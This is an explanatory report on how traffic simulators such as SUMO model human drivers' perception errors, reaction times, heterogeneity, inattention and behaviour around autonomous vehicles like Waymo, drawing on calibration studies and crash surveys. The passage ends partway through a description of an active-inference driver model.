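The driver also ignores small changes. She updates her picture of the scene only when what she perceives differs from what she expects by more than 0.1 × gap × (1 − awareness). At 40 m and an awareness of 0.5, the threshold is 2 m for the gap and 2 m/s for the speed difference. Until a change exceeds the threshold, she assumes the car ahead is moving as it was when she last noticed a change. Like real people, she notices hard braking sooner than gentle slowing. If drifting errors are left out, she notices braking at 4 m/s² after half a second, when the speed difference reaches 2 m/s, and slowing at 0.7 m/s² after about 2.4 seconds, when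 the gap has shrunk by 2 m.

The device does not reproduce a driver who looks away. At the lowest awareness and a gap of 40 m, the thresholds for noticing a change are 3.6 m in the gap and 3.6 m/s in relative speed, so the driver still notices the car ahead braking at 4 m/s² within 0.9 seconds. Someone reading a message for two seconds does not notice even hard braking until she looks up. The device can also make drivers decide less often as their awareness falls, but this option adds no delay by default.

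The effect of awareness on how long errors last is also confusing, because SUMO's code does the opposite of what Lücken and colleagues describe. They write that errors fade faster when the driver is more aware. In the code, θ is a duration that grows with awareness, so errors last about 90 seconds at an awareness of 0.9 and only 10 seconds at 0.1. A careful driver in SUMO therefore makes small mistakes that last a long time.

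The evidence for these simulated perception errors is thin. Lücken and colleagues tuned the errors by hand against one recording, about three minutes long, of one car following another. The simulated driver roughly matched the average gap and the range of gaps and speed differences, but they acknowledge that its speed did not rise and fall as a real driver's does. More recordings would help only up to a point. Erdmann and Wagner note that almost nothing about perception errors can be measured directly, because an observer can see how a driver reacts but not what she perceived.

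### The Human Driver Model

The Human Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues published in 2006, extends a simple car-following equation such as the IDM in four ways.

The first addition is a reaction time T′. The driver responds to the gap, the closing speed and her own speed as they were T′ seconds ago. T′ depends mainly on physiology, while the time gap T reflects driving style, so a driver with quick reactions may still prefer a long time gap.

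Reaction time also differs from the simulator's time step, though researchers sometimes treat the two as the same. Treiber and colleagues found that a 2-second time step had about the same effect as a 1-second reaction time. This is because a driver who decides at intervals uses current information each time, so her delay depends on when in the interval something happens. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* page has a similar warning about actionStepLength, which sets how often a driver makes decisions. A driver who decides once a second may respond to a braking car almost at once or nearly a second late.

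The second addition is estimation error, which drifts the same way as H in SUMO's device. The table compares the two using each source's parameter values.

| | SUMO driver state device, awareness 0.5 | Human Driver Model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in a 40 m gap | 3 m | 2 m |
| Typical error in speed difference at 40 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| Time for an error to fade | about 50 s | about 20 s |
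| Errors in gap and speed difference | always reinforce each other | independent |

The remaining two additions are forms of anticipation. The driver knows that her information is old and corrects for it:

s′ = s − T′·Δv
v′ = v + T′·a,

where s is the gap, Δv the closing speed, v her own speed and a her own acceleration, all as they were T′ seconds ago. If she saw a gap of 40 m a second ago and was closing at 5 m/s, she acts as though the gap is now 35 m. She makes no attempt to predict how other drivers will accelerate, since people cannot judge that reliably. If the car ahead begins to brake during her reaction time, she is still caught out.

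In the Human Driver Model, drivers also look past the car in front. The model adds up the IDM's interaction term, which shrinks with the square of the distance, for each of several cars ahead. In a steady line of traffic, the second car ahead is about twice as far away as the first, so it counts for a quarter as much, and the third counts for a ninth. These extra terms would make drivers leave up to 28% more space. Treiber and colleagues shortened the drivers' preferred gaps to cancel this out, so any improvement in their results comes from reacting earlier to what happens ahead, not from keeping a longer distance.

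### A hundred cars in a line

To test whether anticipation makes up for slow reactions, Treiber and colleagues simulated a line of 100 identical cars behind a lead car. The lead car drove at 15.34 m/s for 1,000 seconds, slowed to 14 m/s over about two seconds, and stayed at that speed. The cars behind it started with gaps of 25.7 m (1.68 seconds). If the line is string stable, the disturbance shrinks as it passes back from car to car. Otherwise it grows, and the cars at the back alternately brake and accelerate, or collide.

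When drivers watched only the car in front, the line was stable for reaction times of up to 0.8 seconds, and this limit held for lines of up to 1,000 cars. When drivers watched five cars ahead, the limit rose to 1.3 seconds. (The paper's introduction gives 1.5 seconds, which does not match its detailed results.) Above that limit, the cars' speeds swung strongly, but there were no crashes until the reaction time exceeded 1.8 seconds. Drivers could avoid a crash even when their reaction time was longer than the 1.68-second gap to the car ahead, because they had already begun to respond to cars further up the road. Watching more than five cars made no significant difference.

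The simulated drivers in this test made no estimation errors, so it covers only delay. A second set of simulations added errors, with traffic on a 20 km single-lane road growing until it exceeded the capacity of a bottleneck. As before, traffic became much steadier when drivers took more cars ahead into account, up to about six. Longer reaction times made traffic less steady and eventually caused crashes. Changing the size of the estimation errors made no essential difference. The simulated jams resembled those recorded on the A9 motorway near Munich, where stop-and-go waves came 6 to 40 minutes apart, but the plain IDM produced waves that followed each other too quickly.

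Adding only delay and noise to make IDM drivers more human will therefore make them drive worse than humans. In the line of 100 cars, drivers with a human reaction time of about a second who watched only the car ahead could not damp out a slowdown of 1.34 m/s, even though they corrected for their own delay. If such drivers surround an autonomous vehicle in a simulation, some of the swerving, braking and rear-end collisions it encounters will come from clumsiness that real drivers do not have. The vehicle may learn to avoid slowing down, and a safety test may count crashes that a human driver behind it would have avoided.

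SUMO's EIDM takes its estimation and driving errors from the Human Driver Model. It has a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, which shortens in critical situations, and it lets the driver take the leader's acceleration into account. But according to the documentation, the setting for how many cars ahead a driver can see is "not yet integrated", so the model lacks the ability that raised the stability limit from 0.8 to 1.3 seconds.

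Gu and Saberi (2019), in *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving*, used the full set of additions to simulate mixed traffic. Their human drivers followed the Human Driver Model, with reaction times that varied between drivers around a mean of 1.2 seconds, and their autonomous vehicles followed the plain IDM. When vehicles often moved between the two ring roads, autonomous vehicles that merged without cooperating made traffic less stable than human drivers did. Much of the difference between human and autonomous driving in such a study comes from what the Human Driver Model adds to the IDM, so the conclusion depends on how well those additions represent human drivers.

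### Noise that lasts

With its default sigmaStep, sigma produces white noise, meaning that each random draw is independent of the one before. But human misjudgements tend to persist. A driver who underestimates a distance now will probably still be underestimating it a second later. Treiber and colleagues used persistent errors for this reason.

Noise of the same size displaces a car much further when each error lasts longer. Suppose a driver's acceleration is typically off by 0.2 m/s² and nothing corrects it. After ten seconds, her car is typically about 1 m from where it should be if the model draws a new error every tenth of a second, and 10 m away if it keeps the first error throughout.

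Even so, when Treiber and colleagues replaced their persistent errors with white noise, the jams looked much the same. Gu and Saberi relied on this result when they chose white noise as the simpler option. Like the plain IDM, white noise suits studies of congestion better than studies of a merge, which involves one driver and lasts perhaps ten seconds. If that driver overestimates the gap ahead, she will be too close for the whole manoeuvre.

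Errors that never fade amount to heterogeneity, or lasting differences between drivers. A driver who always sees gaps as 5% longer than they are behaves like one who prefers shorter gaps, and nobody watching her car could tell the difference. With SUMO's driver state device at an awareness of 0.5, an error keeps about 80% of its size over a ten-second merge, not counting new random changes. During the merge, the driver therefore behaves like either a tailgater or a cautious driver, and an autonomous vehicle's policy that can observe her for a few seconds beforehand could learn to tell which. Over an hour's drive, the same setting makes her alternate between the two.

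## How much do real drivers differ, and do they change around autonomous vehicles?

A designer who gives each simulated driver a fixed time gap assumes that each real driver habitually keeps the same gap. Researchers check this by fitting car-following models to recordings of real drivers and comparing the fitted values between people and between occasions for the same person.

### Fitting a model to one driver

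The procedure, called calibration, needs a recording of one car following another. The researcher picks trial values for the parameters of a model such as the IDM, starts a simulated follower at the real follower's position and speed, and lets it drive behind the recorded leader. The simulated gap drifts away from the real one, and over N time steps the typical size of the error is

E(θ) = √( (1/N) Σ [s_sim(t; θ) − s_real(t)]² ),

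where θ is the set of parameters. A search algorithm changes θ until E is as small as possible. The resulting values describe that driver, or at least that driver during that recording.

Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model*, fitted the IDM to 20 drivers from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, using four variants of their method. Some variants treat each driver separately, while others treat all drivers as members of one population, so that a short recording cannot produce an extreme value. Across all four variants, the desired time gap T was between 2.5 and 2.8 seconds for one car driver and between 1.7 and 1.9 seconds for one truck driver, a larger difference than the choice of method could explain.

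Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 people, mostly under 30, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each made up to four drives of about eight minutes on a three-lane motorway. The researchers fitted the IDM to 487 stretches of close following by 56 of these drivers. At the typical speed of 26 m/s, the middle 80% of drivers kept time gaps from 1.0 to 2.4 seconds, or 26 m to 63 m. This range extends beyond both gaps in the earlier merging example, 33 m and 57 m.

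In road recordings, some of the variation in driving behaviour comes from the cars, since a van accelerates differently from a sports car. *Characterizing driver heterogeneity within stochastic traffic simulation* (2021) avoids this by studying 20 people who took turns driving the same vehicle for a year. Each accelerated in a recognisable way on an open road, and the drivers fell into mild, normal and aggressive groups.

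### The same driver on another occasion

Chen and colleagues also measured how far each driver strayed from their own habits. They modelled the time gap in each stretch of following as

log T = average + driver + drive + stretch,

where each term after the average is a random deviation, and corrected for conditions such as the type of vehicle ahead. Lasting differences between drivers made up 16% of the remaining variance, differences between drives by the same person 29%, and differences between stretches within one drive 55%. The shares add up to correlations. Two stretches from the same drive have a correlation of 0.45 (16% plus 29%), but two stretches by the same person in different drives have a correlation of only 0.16. Knowing that somebody tailgated on one drive therefore helps little in predicting how they will follow on the next.

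Some of this inconsistency is measurement error, because a 15-second stretch gives only a rough estimate of T. When Chen and colleagues kept only stretches of at least 30 seconds, the within-drive share fell to 38%. Across ten versions of the analysis, the share due to lasting differences between drivers ranged from 9% to 37%.

Whole-drive averages depend much more on the driver. Differences between drivers accounted for 52–61% of the variance in the main driving measures, such as the share of following time that a driver spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. Averaging over eight minutes removes most of the momentary variation, so each driver had a fairly stable average but varied widely around it. How a driver behaves in a single merge depends on where they happen to be in that range. On stretches not used for fitting, giving each driver a personal T cut the prediction error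 by only 4% and helped just 27 of 49 drivers.

The four drives took place within about 46 minutes, so the figures don't show how driving varies by day or time of day. Even in that time, the average time gap shrank by 0.13 seconds with each drive as people got used to the simulator.

Drivers show the same inconsistency on real roads. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, fitted two models to three recordings and attributed a large part of the remaining error to drivers changing their style as they drove. In platoon experiments, volunteers repeatedly drive instrumented cars in a line. Chen and colleagues cite high-speed runs by Huang and colleagues in 2018, in which the same driver behaved quite differently from one run to the next.

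Repeated runs also help fit models with built-in randomness, because a single recording shows only one of many things the driver might have done. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) holds out each driver's last two runs for testing and fits two such models to either one or all of the earlier runs. Fitting to all of them brought the simulated runs closer to the test runs for both models, but the improvement was statistically clear for only one model.

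Estimates of how much variation comes from differences between drivers depend heavily on the method. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) calibrates the IDM in two ways on the same data from NGSIM, a set of American recordings from 2005 that much of this research relies on. The variance of the gap error between drivers was 5.9 times the variance within drivers when the model was calibrated to each vehicle separately, but 0.6 times when it was calibrated to a whole platoon.

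Researchers also disagree on how long a driver's deviations last. Zhang and Sun compared drivers' real acceleration with the IDM's and found that the difference was strongly correlated over time for about 1.6 seconds, with no correlation left after about 5. Errors in the Human Driver Model take about 20 seconds to fade. But Zhang and Sun cut their recordings into 4-second pieces to save computing time and treated each as independent, so they would have trouble detecting an error that lasts 20 seconds.

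A simulator that draws T once per car and never changes it makes its drivers more consistent than real people. An autonomous vehicle trained among them can observe a driver for a few seconds and assume the driver will keep behaving the same way, which is riskier on a real road.

### Where calibration goes wrong

Different parameter values can fit the same recording equally well. When Chen and colleagues fitted one set of values to all their drivers, they got a standstill gap s0 of 6.6 m and a time gap T of 0.92 seconds. At 26 m/s, a driver with these values leaves almost the same distance as one with a standstill gap of 2 m and a T of 1.1 seconds. In a jam at 5 m/s, the first driver leaves about 11 m and the second 7.5 m, which could decide whether a merging car fits. The recordings included no stop-and-go traffic, so they cannot be used to tell which pair of values is right.

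The comfortable braking rate b is even less certain. Estimates from the same recordings ranged from 0.7 to 5.4 m/s², depending on the error measure, the smoothing and the choice of stretches. By the approximation used earlier, a simulated driver who needs to brake at 2 m/s² to stop in time would start by braking at 5.7 m/s² with the lowest estimate and at 0.7 m/s² with the highest. The choice of estimate would therefore strongly affect how the simulated driver responds to a sudden merge.

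Short recordings make the problem worse. The highD cameras cover 420 m of road, which a car at 25 m/s crosses in 17 seconds. Zhang and Sun kept only drivers who followed another car for at least 50 seconds. Over 420 m, that means an average speed below about 30 km/h, so their 20 drivers were all in heavy congestion. Drivers in a jam can't reach their desired speed, and the estimate of one driver's desired speed ranged from 56 to 107 km/h, depending on the method.

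I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras along four miles of interstate in Tennessee, can track a car travelling at 25 m/s for more than four minutes. *On the Input Sensitivity of METANET Models* (2026) uses an hour of its rush-hour recordings to calibrate a model of average traffic flow in 400 m blocks, rather than the behaviour of individual drivers.

Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted the IDM to 3.52 million segments of one human driver following another, taken from several public datasets. Each segment lasts four seconds and many overlap, so there are far fewer drivers than segments. The fitted values of b had two peaks, which the researchers traced to two of the datasets, recorded in different driving environments. They warn that fitted parameters reflect the environment as well as the driver. If a designer draws simulated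 drivers from such a collection, some of the apparent differences between drivers will come from the roads where they were recorded.

Because of these difficulties, it is also unclear whether habits go together, for instance whether people who follow closely also brake late. Zhang and Sun found strong correlations between the parameters fitted to a single driver, but those only show which combinations of values fit one recording equally well. Testing whether habits go together would require comparing many well-measured drivers.

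The recordings contain almost no dangerous moments. In Chen and colleagues' data, drivers braked harder than 3 m/s² for 1.1% of the time they spent following closely. If another car cut in, that stretch of following ended, so the fitted values contain no information about how people respond to cut-ins. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) starts with 60 recordings of drivers in congestion and drops three because the driver had anticipated a merge from the next lane, which the models could not reproduce, although those three are the most relevant to an autonomous vehicle trying to merge.

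Models fitted to routine driving can fail in an emergency. Chen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Berghaus and colleagues calibrated four car-following models to each driver in a simulator and then staged an emergency. The drivers braked harder than all four models predicted.

Drivers crash far more often in simulators than on real roads. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, drivers touched the vehicle ahead about 50 times in roughly 3,000 km. At that rate, a driver on a real road would have a collision every few days. Simulator data can show how people behave in the seconds before a crash, but they are a poor guide to how often crashes happen.

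### Measured drivers and SUMO's defaults

Since calibration is so difficult, a designer might prefer to measure how drivers accelerate, brake and follow, and put the measurements directly into the simulator. Schrader, Al Abdraboh and Bittle (2023) tried this in *Comparing Measured Driver Behavior Distributions to Results from Car-Following Models*, using a roadside radar at a signalled junction in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. They simulated the same road in SUMO with three car-following models, first with SUMO's default values and then with values drawn at random from the measurements. They ran each combination 30 times.

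| Average | Measured | Krauss, defaults | Krauss, measured values | IDM, defaults | IDM, measured values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Braking (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Time between cars (s) | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Free-flow speed (km/h) | 80.6 | 78.1 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 73.9 |

The defaults came closer on every average, while the measured values produced long queues and gridlock. This is largely because the parameter a is a driver's maximum acceleration, whereas the radar recorded actual acceleration, which is usually lower. A simulated driver whose maximum is 0.9 m/s² will typically accelerate at a fraction of that. SUMO's default maximum of 2.6 m/s² is far above the measurements but produces about the right behaviour.

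The defaults gave every car the same following parameters, so the simulations missed the variety among real drivers, including those the radar had recorded following most closely. Average values were also easy to match at this junction, because traffic lights control much of what drivers do there.

Schrader and colleagues wanted to keep each driver's acceleration, braking and following distance together, which would have shown whether these habits are linked. Only 48 of the 1,831 vehicles with a usable following time also had clean readings of both accelerating and braking, so they drew each value independently. This creates the unlikely mixtures of habits described earlier.

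### BERTHA's eight types of driver

Researchers in BERTHA, an EU-funded research project, identified eight driver types from behavioural data on about 4,700 drivers, according to *BERTHA*, an article by CCAM, the European partnership for connected and automated driving. Their driver model has parts for perception, thinking, emotional state and control of the car, and it runs in the CARLA simulator. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that the models are available in an open-source repository.

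BERTHA's sample of 4,700 drivers is far larger than those in the calibration studies above. But CCAM doesn't report how common each type of driver is, or whether the information came from recorded driving or questionnaires, and a simulation designer needs to know both. The evidence on within-driver variation also raises the question of how often a driver of one type behaves like another.

Driver types are also useful to autonomous vehicles. Harth (2025), in *Development of Driver Behavior Models for Simulation-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles*, trained one driver model separately on data from different groups of drivers and placed the resulting models in a SUMO traffic simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany. The simulated autonomous vehicles tried to recognise each driver's type and adapt to it. If real drivers change type, this recognition will work less well on the road than in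 the simulation.

### Do people follow autonomous vehicles more closely?

The driver models covered so far all describe people driving among other people. If drivers follow an autonomous vehicle more closely than they follow each other, a simulation using these models will leave too much room behind the autonomous vehicle. This matters because in 48 of the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

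*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews the field experiments, most of which are small. Soni and colleagues tested 18 people, who accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around an autonomous vehicle. Zhao and colleagues found that people changed their behaviour only when they could see that the car ahead was autonomous, which suggests they were responding to what they expected of it. Mahdinia and colleagues had nine drivers follow an autonomous car that used either a human speed profile or its own, and reported steadier traffic and a lower risk of crashing. If those nine drivers each varied as much as Chen and colleagues' drivers did, only a large effect would show up reliably.

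Recordings from real traffic cover many more drivers. According to Chung and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that people kept shorter and less variable time gaps behind autonomous vehicles. Wen and colleagues also found shorter time gaps in Waymo's data, but more erratic driving. The shorter gaps may not be a sign of trust, because an autonomous vehicle that brakes gently is easier to follow closely, whatever the driver behind thinks of it.

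Lyu and colleagues compared their segments of people following human drivers with 2.70 million segments of people following autonomous vehicles. The fitted standstill gap tended to be small behind autonomous vehicles, but the other parameters depended much more on whether the follower was a person or a machine than on which was in front.

Simulator studies conflict more openly. Reddy and colleagues (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that drivers kept shorter time gaps behind an autonomous car than behind a human-driven one. In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues raised the share of automated trucks among the generated vehicles from 20% to 80%, and the share of following time at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. This happened because people spent more of their time behind trucks, and kept further back from trucks than from cars at every share tested, not because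 they had become more cautious in general.

The different result may be due to the experiment's use of 15 m trucks and a virtual-reality headset, in which people tend to underestimate distances by about a quarter on average. Earlier studies on real roads found that drivers followed trucks more closely than cars. The result still shows that average following distance can change a great deal even when no driver changes how they follow a given kind of vehicle.

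### Cutting in front of a robotaxi

Drivers may also take advantage of a vehicle they expect to give way. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a TikTok video in which a woman says she goes first at stop signs when the other car is a Waymo. Only a comparison of many drivers can show whether this is common.

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) used recordings from Waymo's cars to compare 706 cases of a person cutting in ahead of the Waymo with 3,172 cases of a person cutting in ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo and 9.6 m ahead of the human drivers. The difference was about the same when they compared only vehicles travelling at 40–65 km/h.

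The Waymos were also moving faster, so the gaps differ more in time than in distance. At the median speeds, drivers left about 0.6 seconds ahead of the Waymo and about 1.0 ahead of human drivers. Cars cutting in ahead of the Waymo were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it, while those cutting in ahead of human drivers were going 3.8 km/h faster. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign that people expected the Waymo to accommodate them, but a car that pulls in at a higher speed is moving away. At these median speeds, the gap ahead of the Waymo would match the gap ahead of human drivers after about 2.3 seconds.

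Very short gaps were rarer ahead of the Waymo. 9.1% of the cut-ins left it less than 5 m, compared with 14.4% for human drivers, but 68% left it less than 10 m, compared with 52%. A simulation based on human drivers alone would therefore give the autonomous vehicle too many extreme cut-ins, which makes a safety test harsher than real traffic, and too few moderately close ones, which makes it easier.

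The comparison does not prove that people were exploiting the Waymo. Alhuraish and colleagues point out that the Waymo keeps a long following distance, which may itself create the spaces that people move into. They could not observe anyone's intentions, and the human drivers in the comparison were up to 75 m away, where traffic may have been denser. Chung and colleagues extracted 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo dataset, but they present their work as a method and not as a finding about drivers, because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

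### Why the error may grow

Suppose people keep 1.6 seconds behind human-driven cars and 1.4 seconds behind autonomous ones. If a share P of the traffic is autonomous and the vehicles mix at random, a human driver follows an autonomous vehicle with probability P. A model fitted to all-human traffic then overstates human drivers' average time gap by 0.2 × P seconds, which is 0.002 seconds when one car in 100 is autonomous and 0.1 seconds when half are. For studies of traffic flow, this error is negligible now but grows as autonomous vehicles spread.

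A safety test is affected at a much lower share of autonomous vehicles. The driver directly behind the vehicle under test is always following an autonomous vehicle, so the model is wrong by the full 0.2 seconds for that driver even if the test vehicle is the only autonomous one in the city. The same applies to everyone who cuts in ahead of the test vehicle.

Experience may change drivers further. If an autonomous vehicle always yields, a driver does best by taking the gap every time, and a 2018 game-theoretic analysis by Millard-Ball, cited by Alhuraish and colleagues, predicts that this behaviour will spread. However, when Chung and colleagues simulated repeated lane-change encounters, using gains and losses from cooperating that they estimated from the Waymo recordings, cooperation increased over time whatever the share of autonomous vehicles. No one has tested either prediction by following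 the same drivers for years as robotaxis become common around them.

The autonomous vehicles that people are adapting to are changing too. The Waymo dataset dates from 2021. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes cars that used to wait politely at stop signs and now drive more assertively. Drivers who learn that a Waymo no longer gives way may stop cutting in front of it, and a model fitted to how they treated the earlier version would then overestimate how often they cut in.

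One remedy is to let the parameters depend on the vehicle ahead. Lyu and colleagues trained a neural network to generate IDM parameters from the types of the two vehicles, their speeds and the time gap between them. In two-second simulations, the gaps were typically within about 0.75 m of the real ones. Chen and colleagues found little difference in how people followed cars and trucks once they were close. They suggest modelling the effect of vehicle type in earlier decisions that a car-following equation leaves out, such as whether to close the gap or overtake.

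## How are inattention and human error modelled?

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain almost no crashes, so designers who want simulated drivers to make dangerous mistakes need other data. Some start from crash investigations, and others from experiments on how people notice and respond to hazards.

### What crash investigators found

Modellers most often use figures from a US survey. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, reports in *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) that the critical reason lay with a driver in 94% of crashes, with the vehicle in 2% and with the environment in 2%.

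| Driver error | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | inattention, distraction, not looking properly |
| Decision | 33% | driving too fast, misjudging a gap, wrongly assuming what another driver will do |
| Performance | 11% | overcorrecting, poor steering control |
| Non-performance | 7% | mostly sleep |
| Other | 8% | |

NHTSA warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". If a driver glances at the radio while following half a second behind another car on a wet road, the investigator must choose one of the three as the reason. Safety campaigners object to the 94% figure on similar grounds. In Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020), Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network argues that the figure keeps communities from adopting effective policies and road designs. For a modeller, the main problem is that recording one reason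 per crash hides combinations, such as a lapse together with a short gap.

A modeller also cannot use the survey to estimate how often drivers make mistakes, because it only covers mistakes that ended in a crash. Suppose a region has three crashes per million miles. By the survey's shares, recognition errors account for about 1.2 of them. If drivers make such an error once a mile, about one error in 860,000 ends in a crash. If they make one every 100 miles, it is about one in 8,600. Both error rates are consistent with the survey, but an autonomous vehicle would encounter these errors 100 times as often at the first rate as at the second.

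### Drivers with too much to do

The psychologist Ray Fuller described driving as a balance between what the task demands and what the driver is capable of. In 2018, van Lint and Calvert built a driver model on this theory. It adds up the demands on a driver at each moment, for example from following a car, looking for a gap and talking on the phone, and divides the total by her capacity:

saturation = total task demand / capacity.

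The driver is fully aware of her surroundings until her saturation, the demand of her tasks relative to her capacity, reaches a critical level. Above that level, her awareness falls linearly to a minimum. Suppose awareness is 1 up to a saturation of 0.8 and falls to 0.5 at a saturation of 2. Following closely takes up 0.7 of the driver's capacity, so she is fully aware. A phone call that adds 0.5 raises her saturation to 1.2 and lowers her awareness to 0.83. The model converts this 0.17 loss of awareness into a reaction delay and a misjudgement. If the longest possible delay is 2 seconds, she reacts 0.33 seconds late, and she may misread a 40 m gap by about 7 m.

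With SUMO's driver state device, the researcher has to decide when a driver's awareness drops. In a workload model, awareness drops automatically when the traffic becomes demanding, so a driver on the phone becomes even less aware when an autonomous vehicle merges in front of her. Overloaded drivers may also slow down or leave a longer gap, and some versions of the model include this.

Jesse Poland's Delft master's thesis, *Transitioning to autonomous driving* (2024), simulated a motorway with an on-ramp in OpenTrafficSim, which includes a workload model. Some distractions were inside the car, and others were at the roadside and affected everyone who drove past. Higher workloads made driving more disruptive, but this effect shrank as the share of automated vehicles grew.

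Modellers have to choose or fit the numbers in workload models, such as the 0.7 and 0.5 above, because nobody can measure the demand of a phone call and the demand of following a lorry in the same units. Like SUMO's device, these models also leave out drivers who look away altogether.

### Eyes off the road

Glance models represent a driver who looks away completely. The modeller draws the length of each glance from measured durations.

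The danger of a glance away from the road depends on how late the driver can start braking and still avoid a crash. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the leader brakes at 4 m/s² and the follower can brake at 8 m/s². If the follower starts braking t seconds after the leader, she loses 2t² metres of the gap before she brakes and another 2t² metres while she brakes. She avoids a crash if 4t² is less than the gap. With a half-second gap of 15 m, she can start braking up to 1.94 seconds late. If she needs a second to react after looking up, she has to look up within 0.94 seconds of the leader starting to brake.

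Suppose that, of every 100 glances, 95 last one second and 5 last three seconds. The table gives the total time during these glances when the leader could start braking and cause a crash.

| Gap | Longest safe time looking away | Danger from 1-second glances | Danger from 3-second glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.50 s | 47.5 s | 12.5 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 s | 6.0 s | 10.3 s |
| 1 s | 1.74 s | 0 | 6.3 s |
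| 2 s | 2.87 s | 0 | 0.6 s |

The made-up glances help to explain two findings that seem to conflict. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) reports that, in a study that recorded drivers in 100 cars, single glances longer than two seconds significantly increased the risk of a crash. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices use the same two-second limit. But in SHRP2, a larger, later American study, shorter glances led to most of the rear-end incidents. In the table, a three-second glance is always more dangerous than a one-second glance, but short glances are so common that they account for most of the danger to the drivers who follow most closely. A simulation that includes only long glances would therefore miss many of these drivers' crashes.

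The table is based on drivers looking away at random, which real drivers probably don't do. A person is more likely to check a phone on an empty road than while approaching a queue. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström and Wei, 2023) models drivers who divide their glances between the road and another task. These simulated drivers look back at the road to reduce their uncertainty about it, and the timing of their glances resembles people's. If a simulation times glances without regard to traffic, its drivers will look away at worse moments than real drivers do.

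### Why response times vary

The glance example also gives every driver a reaction time of one second, whatever she sees when she looks up. The Human Driver Model uses a fixed reaction time too. In evidence-accumulation models, the response time depends on the situation. The driver gathers evidence that something is wrong and brakes when the total reaches a threshold.

For a driver behind a braking car, the evidence is how fast that car appears to grow. As in Wiedemann's model, this rate is w·Δv/d² for a car of width w at distance d, where Δv is the closing speed. If the leader brakes at a rate a, the closing speed after t seconds is a·t. Ignoring noise and the shrinking gap, the evidence after t seconds is

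E = k·w·a·t² / (2d²),

where k is the driver's sensitivity. Solving for the moment when E reaches the threshold E* gives

t = d × √(2E* / (k·w·a)).

The response time is proportional to the distance, and four times as much braking halves it. A driver who responds in one second at 30 m will take two seconds at 60 m. Experiments have consistently found this kind of pattern, with response times that rise roughly in a straight line with the initial time gap, according to *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025).

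This also affects how quickly a driver responds after a glance away from the road. Suppose the driver who responds in one second at 30 m looks up two seconds after the car ahead started braking. Its image is already growing quickly, so by the same formula she needs only about a quarter of a second to reach the threshold, plus the time to move her foot. A model that adds a full reaction time to every glance would overstate her delay.

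Adding random noise to the evidence produces a distribution of response times, including a few very late ones, instead of a single value. Response times differ between drivers if their thresholds or sensitivities differ, but the noise makes even one driver's response time vary across identical events.

The same approach works for a driver who is deciding whether to turn across oncoming traffic. The evidence now has two thresholds, +B for going and −B for waiting. If it drifts at an average rate v with noise of strength σ, the probability that she goes is

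P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vB/σ²)).

With B and σ both equal to 1, a driver facing a comfortable gap (v = 2) goes 98% of the time and takes half a second on average to decide. At a marginal gap (v = 0.2), she goes 60% of the time and takes about a second. Drivers will therefore be least predictable to an autonomous vehicle at marginal gaps, and those who do go will start late. MOBIL's drivers, by contrast, decide immediately and always make the same choice in the same situation.

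### Drivers who plan under surprise

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to make progress, stay in her lane and avoid hitting anything. She favours plans with a low "expected free energy", a score that is lower when a plan is likely to lead to what she prefers or to reduce her uncertainty.

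Schumann and colleagues, at Delft and Waymo, used this theory to model how drivers avoid collisions. At each time step, the simulated driver does the following:

1. She observes how large the other vehicle appears and how fast it is growing. She can't detect growth below a threshold.
2. She imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that follow traffic norms. Once the other driver breaks a norm, she takes further violations more seriously.
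3. She works out how badly her current plan is likely to turn out, and adds this "surprise" to a running total.
4. If the total reaches a threshold, she compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. Otherwise she continues with the old plan.
5. She acts, taking 0.2 seconds to move her foot between the pedals.

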